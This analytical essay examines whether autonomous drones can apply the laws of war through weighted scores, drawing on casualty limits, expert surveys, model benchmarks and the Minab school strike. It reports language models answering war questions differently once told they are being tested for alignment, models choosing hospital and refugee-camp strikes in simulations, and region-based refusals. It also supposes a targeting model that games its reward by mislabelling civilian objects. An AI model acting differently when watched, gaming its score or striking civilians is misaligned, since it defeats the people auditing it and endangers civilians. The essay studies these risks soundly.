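In Engelsberg Ideas, Omand lists the principles he would build into AI-powered drones: necessity, proportionality, the protection of civilians, the avoidance of collateral damage, and acting only with "a reasonable prospect of success". He says they come from the laws of war and the Geneva Conventions, and most of them do, with some adjustment. The law requires attackers to minimise collateral damage but allows for some. Military necessity does not excuse breaking a rule unless the rule makes an exception, as Article 54 does for a state that destroys food or water supplies on territory it controls while resisting an invasion.

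The exception is the prospect of success, which comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when to go to war. Under this principle, a government should not send people to die in a war it cannot win. Articles 48 to 57 of the protocol contain no such test for an individual attack, and soldiers may lawfully fight a hopeless rearguard action. A drone programmed with this principle as a fixed rule might not defend a position that was about to fall.

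The chance of success still matters to proportionality. An attack with a one in ten chance of destroying the mortar offers less military advantage than one almost certain to destroy it, so it justifies less harm to the family. Engineers could include that probability in the estimate of military advantage and drop the separate principle.

Mixing just war theory with the law of targeting could do more damage with proportionality, because just war theory has its own version, which weighs the harm of a whole war against the reasons for fighting it. If a drone's formula counted the nation's survival as the benefit of a strike, almost any number of civilian deaths would look acceptable. The law of targeting avoids this by counting only the attack's military advantage as the benefit, regardless of whose cause is just.

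Omand's questions for the human operator also leave out advance warnings and the duty to stop an attack when the facts change. Both are easy to add, and he did not offer the list as a finished code.

### The casualty limits armies have used

Omand can fairly reply that armies already put numbers on civilian deaths. For years the United States set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask someone more senior for approval.

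The idea of setting a limit on civilian deaths in advance grew out of a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found him leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida forbade a strike because four people near him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that the four were bodyguards, though nobody could prove it at the time. Some months later, Gersten says, commanders met to agree on limits. Much like Omand, they wanted to save time. With a limit of six, for example, a general could strike without an argument if four bystanders were present.

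The limits varied widely. Gersten recalls a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* gives 30 for Iraq just after the 2003 invasion, 6 there after 2010, and as low as 1 in Afghanistan during the troop surge. The war against ISIS began with a limit of zero. By April 2016, officials were telling Military Times of limits of 10 or more in parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi, sometimes for a single city block and a few hours. The limits depended on the importance of the target and how much political damage officials in Washington feared from civilian deaths, while international law had not changed between these campaigns.

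A former senior military lawyer described a cut-off for civilian deaths to BuzzFeed News as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". It does not determine whether the attack is lawful. Killing five civilians to hit one sentry could be disproportionate even under a limit of 30, and killing two to destroy a missile launcher could be lawful under a limit of zero if a senior officer agreed. Geoffrey Corn, another former military lawyer, said no table in law or doctrine showed that "a tank is worth two civilian casualties".

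An autonomous drone would have to use such a limit differently. When a strike would exceed the limit, a pilot's commander could telephone a general for approval. Gersten sometimes woke one at night to ask for a value of 15, and says the answer was yes every time. A drone that has lost its link, or has only three seconds to act, can't ask anybody. Its limit would have to be absolute, which is workable but stricter than American practice was. Below the limit, the drone would still need some way to judge whether the deaths were excessive for that particular target.

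AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die. This allowed them to attack even ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. The military also removed a daily limit on the number of civilians put at risk, though from November 2023 it halved the 20-civilian limit for low-level targets. It acknowledged changing the rules but said its forces had acted lawfully.

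Inaccurate estimates of civilian deaths may be a bigger problem than the limits on how many are allowed. The Israeli military often relied on what the newspaper called "a crude statistical model", based mainly on mobile phone use. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, told Defense Daily that planners used old census figures for Iraq, and that the Pentagon no longer compared its predictions with the actual deaths. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, and over 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. If the estimate of civilian deaths was close to zero, giving more weight to civilian lives would not have saved them.

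The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, saying it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed and said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. American policy has since loosened further. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force. Weights inside a weapon would be open to the same political pressures, and changing them would take less effort than ending a programme.

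### A worked example of a weighted score

In its simplest form, the weighted score that Omand seems to have in mind looks like this:

score = (*w*₁ × *x*₁) + (*w*₂ × *x*₂) + …

Here each *x* is a rating, such as military advantage, and each *w* is the weight a commander has given it. If civilian deaths are one of the considerations, their weight is negative. With two considerations, the score of a strike is

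(*m* × military advantage) − (*c* × expected civilian deaths)

and the strike beats doing nothing if this comes out above zero. The two weights together fix an exchange rate. Suppose destroying the mortar is worth 10 points and *m* is 1. If *c* is 2, the machine will accept anything under five deaths. If *c* is 0.5, it will accept anything under twenty. Nothing in the law says which is right.

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, which reports research partly funded by the US Department of Defense, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) describe a small example with an imaginary autonomous weapon. An enemy armoured column is slowly approaching a friendly patrol, and neither the weapon's sensors nor outside intelligence has detected any civilians. The weapon scores its situation on force protection, which represents the military advantage of engaging,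 and proportionality, which represents the ethical side. A higher proportionality score means that the weapon is more likely to be allowed to fire.

They compare two scenarios. In the first, protecting the patrol is more prominent, and in the second, the ethical questions are more complex. The first scores 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. These are averages of random samples, 300 for each figure, which take the place of real simulated battles. A higher total means that a scenario is more suitable for using the weapon. Everything then depends on the weights, which Akay and colleagues calculate in three ways:

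| How they set the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Gap from an expert's figures | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy compared with the other consideration | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

For example, 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94. The first and third methods favour the first scenario, and the second method reverses the order. The two scenarios tie when force protection has a weight of about 0.46, so moving the first pair of weights by less than a tenth would be enough to reverse their order.

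All three methods set the weights without anyone being asked how much a civilian life matters. The first starts with variance, which measures how much a score varies from one situation to the next. For force protection, the variance is 7.0 in the first scenario and 2.5 in the second, or 74% and 26% of the total. For proportionality, it is 1.0 and 4.0, or 20% and 80%. Akay and colleagues then calculate the entropy of each pair of shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. The entropies are 0.58 and 0.50, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights of 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality.

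This calculation doesn't fit the reason they give for it. They say a consideration should count for less if its variance is similar in every scenario, because then it does little to tell the scenarios apart. But entropy is highest for those considerations, so force protection, which has the more even shares, gets the larger weight. If they had measured how far each entropy falls short of its maximum, which gives more weight to uneven shares, force protection would have had a weight of about 0.38 and the other consideration about 0.62. The second scenario would then have scored higher, by 9.25 to 8.15.

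The second method uses shares that a human expert supplied in advance: 70% and 30% for force protection, and 10% and 90% for proportionality. A consideration receives more weight the further its simulated shares are from the expert's. The expert's shares were close to the simulated ones for force protection but further off for proportionality, which therefore gets 93% of the weight. This high weight reflects the size of the disagreement rather than a humane judgment about civilian deaths. If the expert had matched the simulated shares for proportionality exactly, its weight would have been zero. The third method gives equal weights whenever there are only two considerations, whatever the data.

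Akay and colleagues acknowledge that the importance they calculate differs from the importance a person would assign, which they assume a commander has already built into the scales. They also assume that someone has found acceptable ways to measure the ethical considerations, and they leave measures of proportionality to future work. Their method is mainly meant to sort through large numbers of simulated scenarios before a human commander chooses the final course of action. But they add that an autonomous weapon could use the same approach to derive its own weights and decide whether to fire, with or without figures from a human. Omand could not then hold "the commander who set the weights" responsible, because the weapon would have derived them itself.

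The example therefore shows that the arithmetic is trivial and that the choice of weights can decide the outcome. It is not evidence that a machine can judge proportionality, because the proportionality scores were inputs.

### Comparing things that have no common unit

Civilian deaths can be counted, but military advantage has no natural unit. The ICTY committee saw the difficulty as one of comparing "unlike quantities and values". It listed several questions that the law leaves open, including what to count on each side and how much risk to their own troops commanders must accept to spare civilians. In their example, Akay and colleagues use force protection as the measure of military advantage, so they take a position on the last question without arguing for it.

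People do compare unlike things. A government that decides whether to pay for a safer road junction is weighing lives against money, whether or not it writes down a price. A commander who attacks the mortar has treated it as worth the risk to the family. Omand could say that the exchange rate exists anyway, and that it is better to have it in a log than in somebody's head. That is a good reply to the claim that weighing is impossible, but people can compare things without having a stable rate. Someone may be sure that destroying an ammunition dump justifies endangering one farmer, and that destroying a stock of warm socks does not justify bombing a refugee camp, without knowing how many farmers the attack on the dump would justify endangering.

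A cautious design could use this by having the commander give the machine a range of weights instead of one. The machine would attack only if the attack was acceptable at every weight in the range. With the mortar worth 10 points and *c* anywhere between 0.5 and 2, it could attack if it expected three deaths but not if it expected ten. If an attack was acceptable at only some of the weights, the machine would ask a person or hold fire. This design would handle the committee's easy cases well, but the machine would hold fire in many of the difficult urban attacks for which Omand wants a moral code.

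Military advantage also depends on what else is happening in the war. Destroying one of three bridges over a river may achieve almost nothing if the other two are standing, but it may stop an army if they are already gone. If three drones each assessed only their own bridge, each might calculate that its attack was not worthwhile, even though the three attacks together would be. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The statute of the International Criminal Court, under which harm is a crime only if it is "clearly excessive", likewise refers to the "overall" advantage.

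Headquarters can deal with part of this by giving each target a value before launch, but the values go out of date. If the enemy has since crossed the river, the bridge may be worth nothing, and a drone with no radio link will still attack it based on the old value. An expiry time on each value would help, though the drone would then have to abandon some attacks that were still justified.

Civilian harm also adds up across a campaign. Twenty strikes that each risk two lives may seem acceptable individually, while a combined toll of forty deaths may not. In a judgment of January 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the legal grey area might together be unlawful. The committee was more doubtful and held that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because the attacks add up. Under either view, a drone that assesses only its current strike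 cannot track the total, so the army has to do so.

### Experts who judged the same attack

If experienced people gave similar answers to the same case, engineers could fit the weights to those answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Unreliable Protection*, surveying 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, everyone read two wartime scenarios and was asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

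The researchers tested whether experts' answers were close to one another, responded to factors that ought to matter, and resisted biases. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the public, responded well to the relevant factors. But neither group of experts reached reasonable agreement on the cases. The level of agreement among Americans also differed greatly from that among non-Americans, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

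Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the problem in terms close to Omand's formula. He said there ought to be a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, but "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient.

This is strong evidence that the law does not already contain the weights, but weaker evidence against using a machine. Two scenarios on paper are a small sample, and people's answers may vary more when they are asked for an exact number than when they are asked to approve or refuse a particular strike. The disagreement is also between humans, which is awkward for critics of Omand. Civilians' safety now depends on which officer is on duty, whereas a fleet of drones with identical weights would at least treat like cases alike. But a harsh setting would affect every drone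 that carried it, while a harsh officer affects only the strikes that officer approves.

The experts' judgments followed relevant factors, which suggests a more modest use for machines. Software could learn from the experts that a more valuable target justifies more risk, or that waiting is worthwhile when it has no downside. A person would still have to set the overall level of tolerance openly, as a matter of policy. Researchers have also tried to infer the weights given to such factors from the choices of large language models.

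Who chooses the weights would matter a great deal. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, describes six later studies by Statman and others with thousands of Israeli and American participants. In most of them, a country under attack prepares to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area, and participants state the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. Right-leaning participants consistently gave higher numbers than left-leaning ones, even when the countries were imaginary. Telling participants what others on their own political side thought did not change their answers. The participants were members of the public, and trained commanders might differ less, but the pattern makes it hard to present any one set of weights as a neutral reading of the law.

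Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute, who was involved in the experiment, argues that since nobody agrees on the number, armies should concentrate on careful procedure before an attack and investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 article by three of the experiment's researchers, expresses serious doubt that experts can give practical guidance on such cases, and turns to virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Cohen's advice is easier to build into a weapon, because engineers can program a drone to check that someone looked for civilians within the past hour but have no specification for good character.

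### Rules that must not have a price

Some legal rules can't be applied by weighing outcomes, even with perfect weights. An attacker could put an enemy general out of action by bombing the headquarters, knowing that the general's daughter is visiting and will probably die, or by killing the daughter at school so that grief makes the general useless. If both attacks have the same military effect and kill one civilian, a formula that counts only outcomes gives them the same score. The law allows the attacker to weigh the daughter's death against the military advantage in the first case, but forbids the second attack whatever the gain, because under Article 51 civilians "shall not be the object of attack".

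Raising the weight on civilian deaths does not solve the problem. If the software subtracts 1,000 points for each death, the machine will kill the daughter once the general is worth 1,001. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would also rule out bombing the headquarters, or making any attack with the slightest chance of killing a civilian. The two plans differ in what the attacker is aiming at, so the software needs a separate check on the target before any scoring begins.

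The protocol contains other limits of this kind. Nobody may attack a person who has surrendered, order that there be no survivors, or attack civilians in reprisal. Article 57 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises an attack on civilians, so a favourable balance cannot excuse one. Some limits have exceptions, but only under set conditions. An army may not attack a dam, even one that is a military objective, if the flood could cause severe losses among civilians. That protection ceases only if someone uses the dam for other than its normal function, in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. A programmer can write this as a list of tests that must all come out true, however valuable the target.

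Omand could accept all of this and keep most of his proposal if he had the drone apply prohibitions before the weights, as Arkin's ethical governor did. The duty to minimise harm would still apply to any attack the prohibitions allowed.

Such a system could still go wrong if the software that labels targets is also trained to earn a high score. A power station that serves both a barracks and a hospital may be a military objective, depending on its contribution to the fighting. A model that is rewarded for military results and also decides what counts as a military objective may learn to apply the label too broadly. It could then attack civilian objects without recording a violation, because it had labelled them military objectives. One team should therefore build and test the labelling software, and another the scoring software.

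Because a drone may be uncertain whether a target is a civilian, a rule against attacking civilians also needs a numerical threshold for certainty, like the one in Arkin's governor. Someone must choose that threshold, and might reasonably set it lower for a drone defending a platoon under fire than for one searching for targets without time pressure. But if the threshold also falls as the suspected target's value rises, a drone could attack a possible general on evidence too weak to justify attacking a possible private, and a civilian who resembles a general would have less protection than the law requires.

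## How machines and people perform when tested

Two of Omand's premises are predictions that experiments can test. He expects that engineers can train an AI to apply the laws of war, and that such an AI will make fewer errors than people do under pressure. Researchers published four relevant experiments between October 2025 and September 2026, three on general-purpose language models that answered written scenarios and one on a simulated drone. None of the researchers tested a finished weapon or a system that an army had trained to choose targets.

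### Whether trained models avoid civilian targets

Language models learn from text that includes the Geneva Conventions and a great deal of commentary on them, so it is reasonable to hope that they would spare hospitals without special training. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this in 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since superseded. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

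All three models chose some civilian targets:

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA did clearly worse than Gemini, though the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o could be chance. The six countries could take 252 actions in each simulation. A model choosing at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets, so even LLaMA avoided such targets most of the time. But the law does not permit even an occasional raid on a hospital. Poor target recognition can't explain these strikes, because the menu named the targets plainly.

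Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This increase matters more for software that plans a campaign over many days than for a drone on a single short flight.

The models were playing heads of government, and Drinkall acknowledges that giving them so many strike options could have encouraged aggression. There was no human comparison, so nobody knows what officers would have done with the same menu. The experiment does show that a model can choose a forbidden target even when the options identify it. A simple list of prohibitions, applied before the model's choice took effect, would have stopped all of these civilian strikes. That is a reason to constrain a trained model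 with fixed rules rather than rely on training alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and included legal problems such as human shields or a military post beside a protected building. They asked nine models for a plan of action. The compliance score in the table is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans met, and the last column shows how often the model declined to answer.

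| Model | Compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19% and restricted weapons for 11%. The largest models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the smallest often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Some of the subtle mistakes may only be disagreements with the three military lawyers who wrote the scoring checklists, because experts disagree widely about proportionality.

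The best score is encouraging for Omand's third premise, since Claude had no special training in targeting. Claude still failed to observe about one constraint in twelve. Whether that is good or bad depends on how officers would do on the same scenarios, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to identify that a legal constraint applied, because the models that identified more constraints also complied with more of them. This is weak evidence, since a more capable model will tend to do better on any two measures. A second result is better evidence. When the five models that can write out their reasoning before answering did so, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore suggest telling the model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything, as a simple safeguard.

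### Working on board with poor information

The models that did best run in data centres, which a drone can't reach when its communications are jammed. It would have to rely on whatever model its own hardware can run.

Li and colleagues ran the three smallest models on a gaming laptop to imitate such hardware. They also compressed the models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which made them somewhat faster but much less lawful. Llama 3.2-3B's compliance fell by about three quarters, from 31% to 7.5%, while its score for tactical quality fell by less than half. An army that checked only a compressed model's tactics could miss most of the damage.

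The small models were also slow, taking 27 to 31 seconds on average to reach a decision before compression. Even after compression, they met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. The person in Omand's essay has three seconds, and on this hardware the machine would take longer. Asking it to reason first would add to the delay.

These results are strong evidence against using a small general-purpose language model to make a drone's moral decisions. They are much weaker evidence about specialised software, which can classify a camera image in a fraction of a second without generating text. Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 also date from 2024, and small models are improving.

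Missing information also made the large models perform worse. Li and colleagues randomly deleted sentences from the scenarios and scored the tactical quality of the plans from 0 to 1. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were deleted, and to 0.52 at 60%. Contradictory reports did more harm, with Claude scoring 0.48 when 40% of the facts were replaced by conflicting ones.

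The way the models failed is more worrying than their scores. Given two reports that disagreed, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. If details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but the troop numbers remained, they often just compared the troop numbers. They did not consistently become cautious or ask for clarification. This behavior is close to the opposite of what the legal presumption of civilian status requires.

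### Seeing bystanders and sparing them

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), funded by DARPA, is the closest of the four experiments to a working weapon. The researchers developed a method for grading autonomous systems and tried it on a simple simulated quadcopter. The drone searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, then identifies it and marks it as a target. The researchers created 215 configurations by varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they stood.

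Diller and colleagues grade the drone by breaking five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a computer can measure. One might be whether the drone detected a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that showed it. Each measurement also gets a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, based on the easiest condition in the run. Spotting a vehicle from a great height in almost no rain therefore counts as easy, because the lack of rain might explain the success.

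The drone was good at telling military vehicles and personnel from civilian ones, and it usually accomplished its mission. It did badly at holding back when bystanders were near a target, even in easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

The drone could recognise bystanders but marked the target anyway, probably because nobody had programmed it to hold back. Diller and colleagues list several conditions for engaging a target, such as having views of it from different angles and the same label in successive frames. These conditions all concern certainty about the target, not who else is there. If nobody programmed the drone to hold back, its failure is little evidence of whether engineers could make it do so.

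The failure is still a useful warning about how armies buy equipment, because a buyer who looked only at recognition and completed missions would have been pleased with this drone. Omand justifies changing his mind largely by arguing that AI has become better at such tasks, but here good recognition did not protect the people standing beside the radar.

The drone only marked targets and did not fire. A rule against marking anything near a bystander is also stricter than the law. The scores can also make a worse performance look better to a reader who ignores the separate confidence figure. In a worked example, a drone that passes every measurement scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest one, that item drops out of the calculation, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67%.

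### Whether a test predicts conduct in war

A weapon could do well in tests but behave differently in use. Two of the studies give reasons to take this possibility seriously for language models.

Developers train many models to decline violent requests, but Li and colleagues found that refusal rates are a poor guide for a buyer who wants a model that follows the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often when it did answer. The commercial models refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet countries, which involved similar violence and legal problems. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to company policy and keyword filters.

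The researchers had removed the country names, so the pattern also suggests that the models recognised some of the wars. The researchers had checked the scenarios for signs that models had memorised them, but the more rigorous check works only on open models.

For a weapon, refusing means holding fire. That may be right for a drone looking for fighters in a town, but it could lead to the loss of a ship that depends on the weapon for defence. In either case the decision should depend on the facts of the attack, so a filter that reacts to the region would be a poor moral guide.

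The scoring of these tests is uncertain too. Three of the nine language models tested in *WARBENCH* also judged the answers, by majority vote. When Li and colleagues compared these judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, the judges, using the lawyers' checklists, agreed with the experts 85% to 93% of the time. The individual judges' error is therefore about as large as Claude's reported rate of violations. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for this to matter, but a difference such as 92% versus 88.5% is too small to justify choosing one supplier over another.

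Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that models answered differently when told they were being tested for alignment. Chupilkin asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. The prompt forecast the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either low or high, which made 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

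With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29 points. It fell for every model, by between 5 and 27 points. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of them when it was included.

Chupilkin found that concern for civilians became the strongest influence on the models once they had read about a test, largely because the arguments for war lost influence. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 standard deviations to 0.79, and that of domestic support fell from 0.60 to 0.30. The effect of civilian victims rose from 0.81 to 0.88, a change small enough to be due to chance.

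Starting a war is a political decision, and these results can't show how a drone would treat a mortar crew beside an occupied house. Chupilkin tried only one very blunt sentence, which an image classifier couldn't interpret, and does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

The experiment matters if a weapon's moral code is a language model. Omand wants weights that an auditor can inspect, but the weights an auditor inferred from a model's answers in an announced test would differ from those that govern its answers at other times. Testers can reduce the problem by making trials look like ordinary operations, though that is difficult when a trial uses simulated data. An explicit formula avoids the problem because its weights stay the same whether or not a test is announced.

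### Fear, anger and soldiers' conduct

Omand's fourth premise compares machines with people, but none of these experiments does. A machine that makes many mistakes could still be an improvement if soldiers make more.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has made the best-known case that machines could behave better than people. In his 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain, or be sacrificed. Its judgement isn't clouded by fear, anger or a desire to avenge dead friends. People under stress also tend to fit new information into what they already expect, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988, and Arkin thinks designers can avoid this in machines. He adds that robots may have better sensors and can combine information faster. A robot working beside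 soldiers could also report their abuses, which might make the soldiers behave better.

Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when there was no need. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

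The last finding fits Arkin's argument, because a drone won't mistreat someone in response to a comrade's death. But the survey measured soldiers' attitudes and the abuse they admitted to, most of which fell well short of killing. It gives no figure for how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which a comparison with an autonomous weapon would need.

People can also improve. Warner and colleagues reported in The Lancet in 2011 on an American unit that received ethics training while in Iraq. The share of soldiers who reported needless damage to private property fell from about 14% before the training to 5% after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no control group, so other changes in the war may explain part of the difference. Still, a fair comparison should be between well-trained soldiers and well-designed weapons.

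Removing emotion doesn't remove every cause of bad decisions. The models in Drinkall's simulations were in no danger and had nobody to avenge, yet they chose deadlier targets as the crises went on. Many human errors also have little to do with fear for one's own life. On 29 August 2021, American forces used a drone to follow a white car around Kabul for about eight hours. They mistook the driver, who worked for an American aid organisation, for an Islamic State bomber and killed him and nine other people, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

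The people who made that mistake feared another attack on the airport, where a bomber had killed 13 American service members three days earlier. But they weren't under fire, and they had most of a day to think. Arkin could reasonably cite the case as an example of people seeing what they expect. A machine would have avoided the error only if it had better information or weighed the same information more sceptically, and the *WARBENCH* results on contradictory reports give little reason to assume it would.

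### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, is the deadliest recent case for comparing human and machine error. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to KEYT, Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by late November, so what follows depends mostly on leaks and satellite pictures.

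The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that the school was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, citing American media, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Seven years later the database still listed the site as military.

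Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also blames cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

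Accounts of AI's part in the disaster have changed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials blamed the people who compile and review target lists. The site had probably been on such a list for years, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

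Reports in September put more blame on over-reliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to CCTV's summary. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. People failed to update a file, and others trusted software to catch such errors. Reports that officials ignored alerts are harder to reconcile with reports that staff waited for Maven to raise one, though they may concern different software. There is little evidence that an AI chose the school by itself.

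Minab doesn't directly support Omand's fourth premise, though he could cite it as proof of poor human judgement. He compares machines with people who have seconds to decide, whereas here people had years to correct a file. An autonomous drone with the same file would have hit the same building. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that using outdated imagery was common in operations. A faster weapon would therefore often start from the same poor information.

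The case for using AI as a checker is much stronger. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope software could compare military files with public services like Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks may save a school, though people will lose some time to false alarms. But people in a hurry can ignore an alarm, as they reportedly did before Minab.

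Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI that copies existing military tasks could make that error faster. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them.

### One error across a whole fleet

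Even if a drone made wrongful attacks at the same rate as a soldier, the attacks could follow a very different pattern. Different soldiers make different mistakes. One may be tired and another may misread a map, while a third notices that something looks odd and stops. Drones with identical software will usually make the same mistake in the same conditions.

Suppose that an army carries out 1,000 attacks a month and that 1% of them are wrongful. If human crews make their mistakes independently, most months will have between 4 and 16 wrongful attacks. A fleet of drones could have the same average but a very different pattern if every drone shared one software fault, such as mistaking tractors under wet tarpaulins for artillery. If the conditions that trigger the fault arise in one month out of a hundred, all 1,000 attacks in that month could be wrongful. The long-run average would then still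 be 1%, but a commander might well see no wrongful attacks in five years and conclude that the fleet doesn't make mistakes.

Most real cases would lie between these extremes. If *n* is the number of attacks, *p* the chance that any one is wrongful, and *r* the correlation between errors in any two attacks, the standard deviation of the monthly total is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 when the correlation between errors, *r*, is zero, and about 32 when *r* is 0.1. Even a fairly weak correlation can therefore lead to months with far more errors than average.

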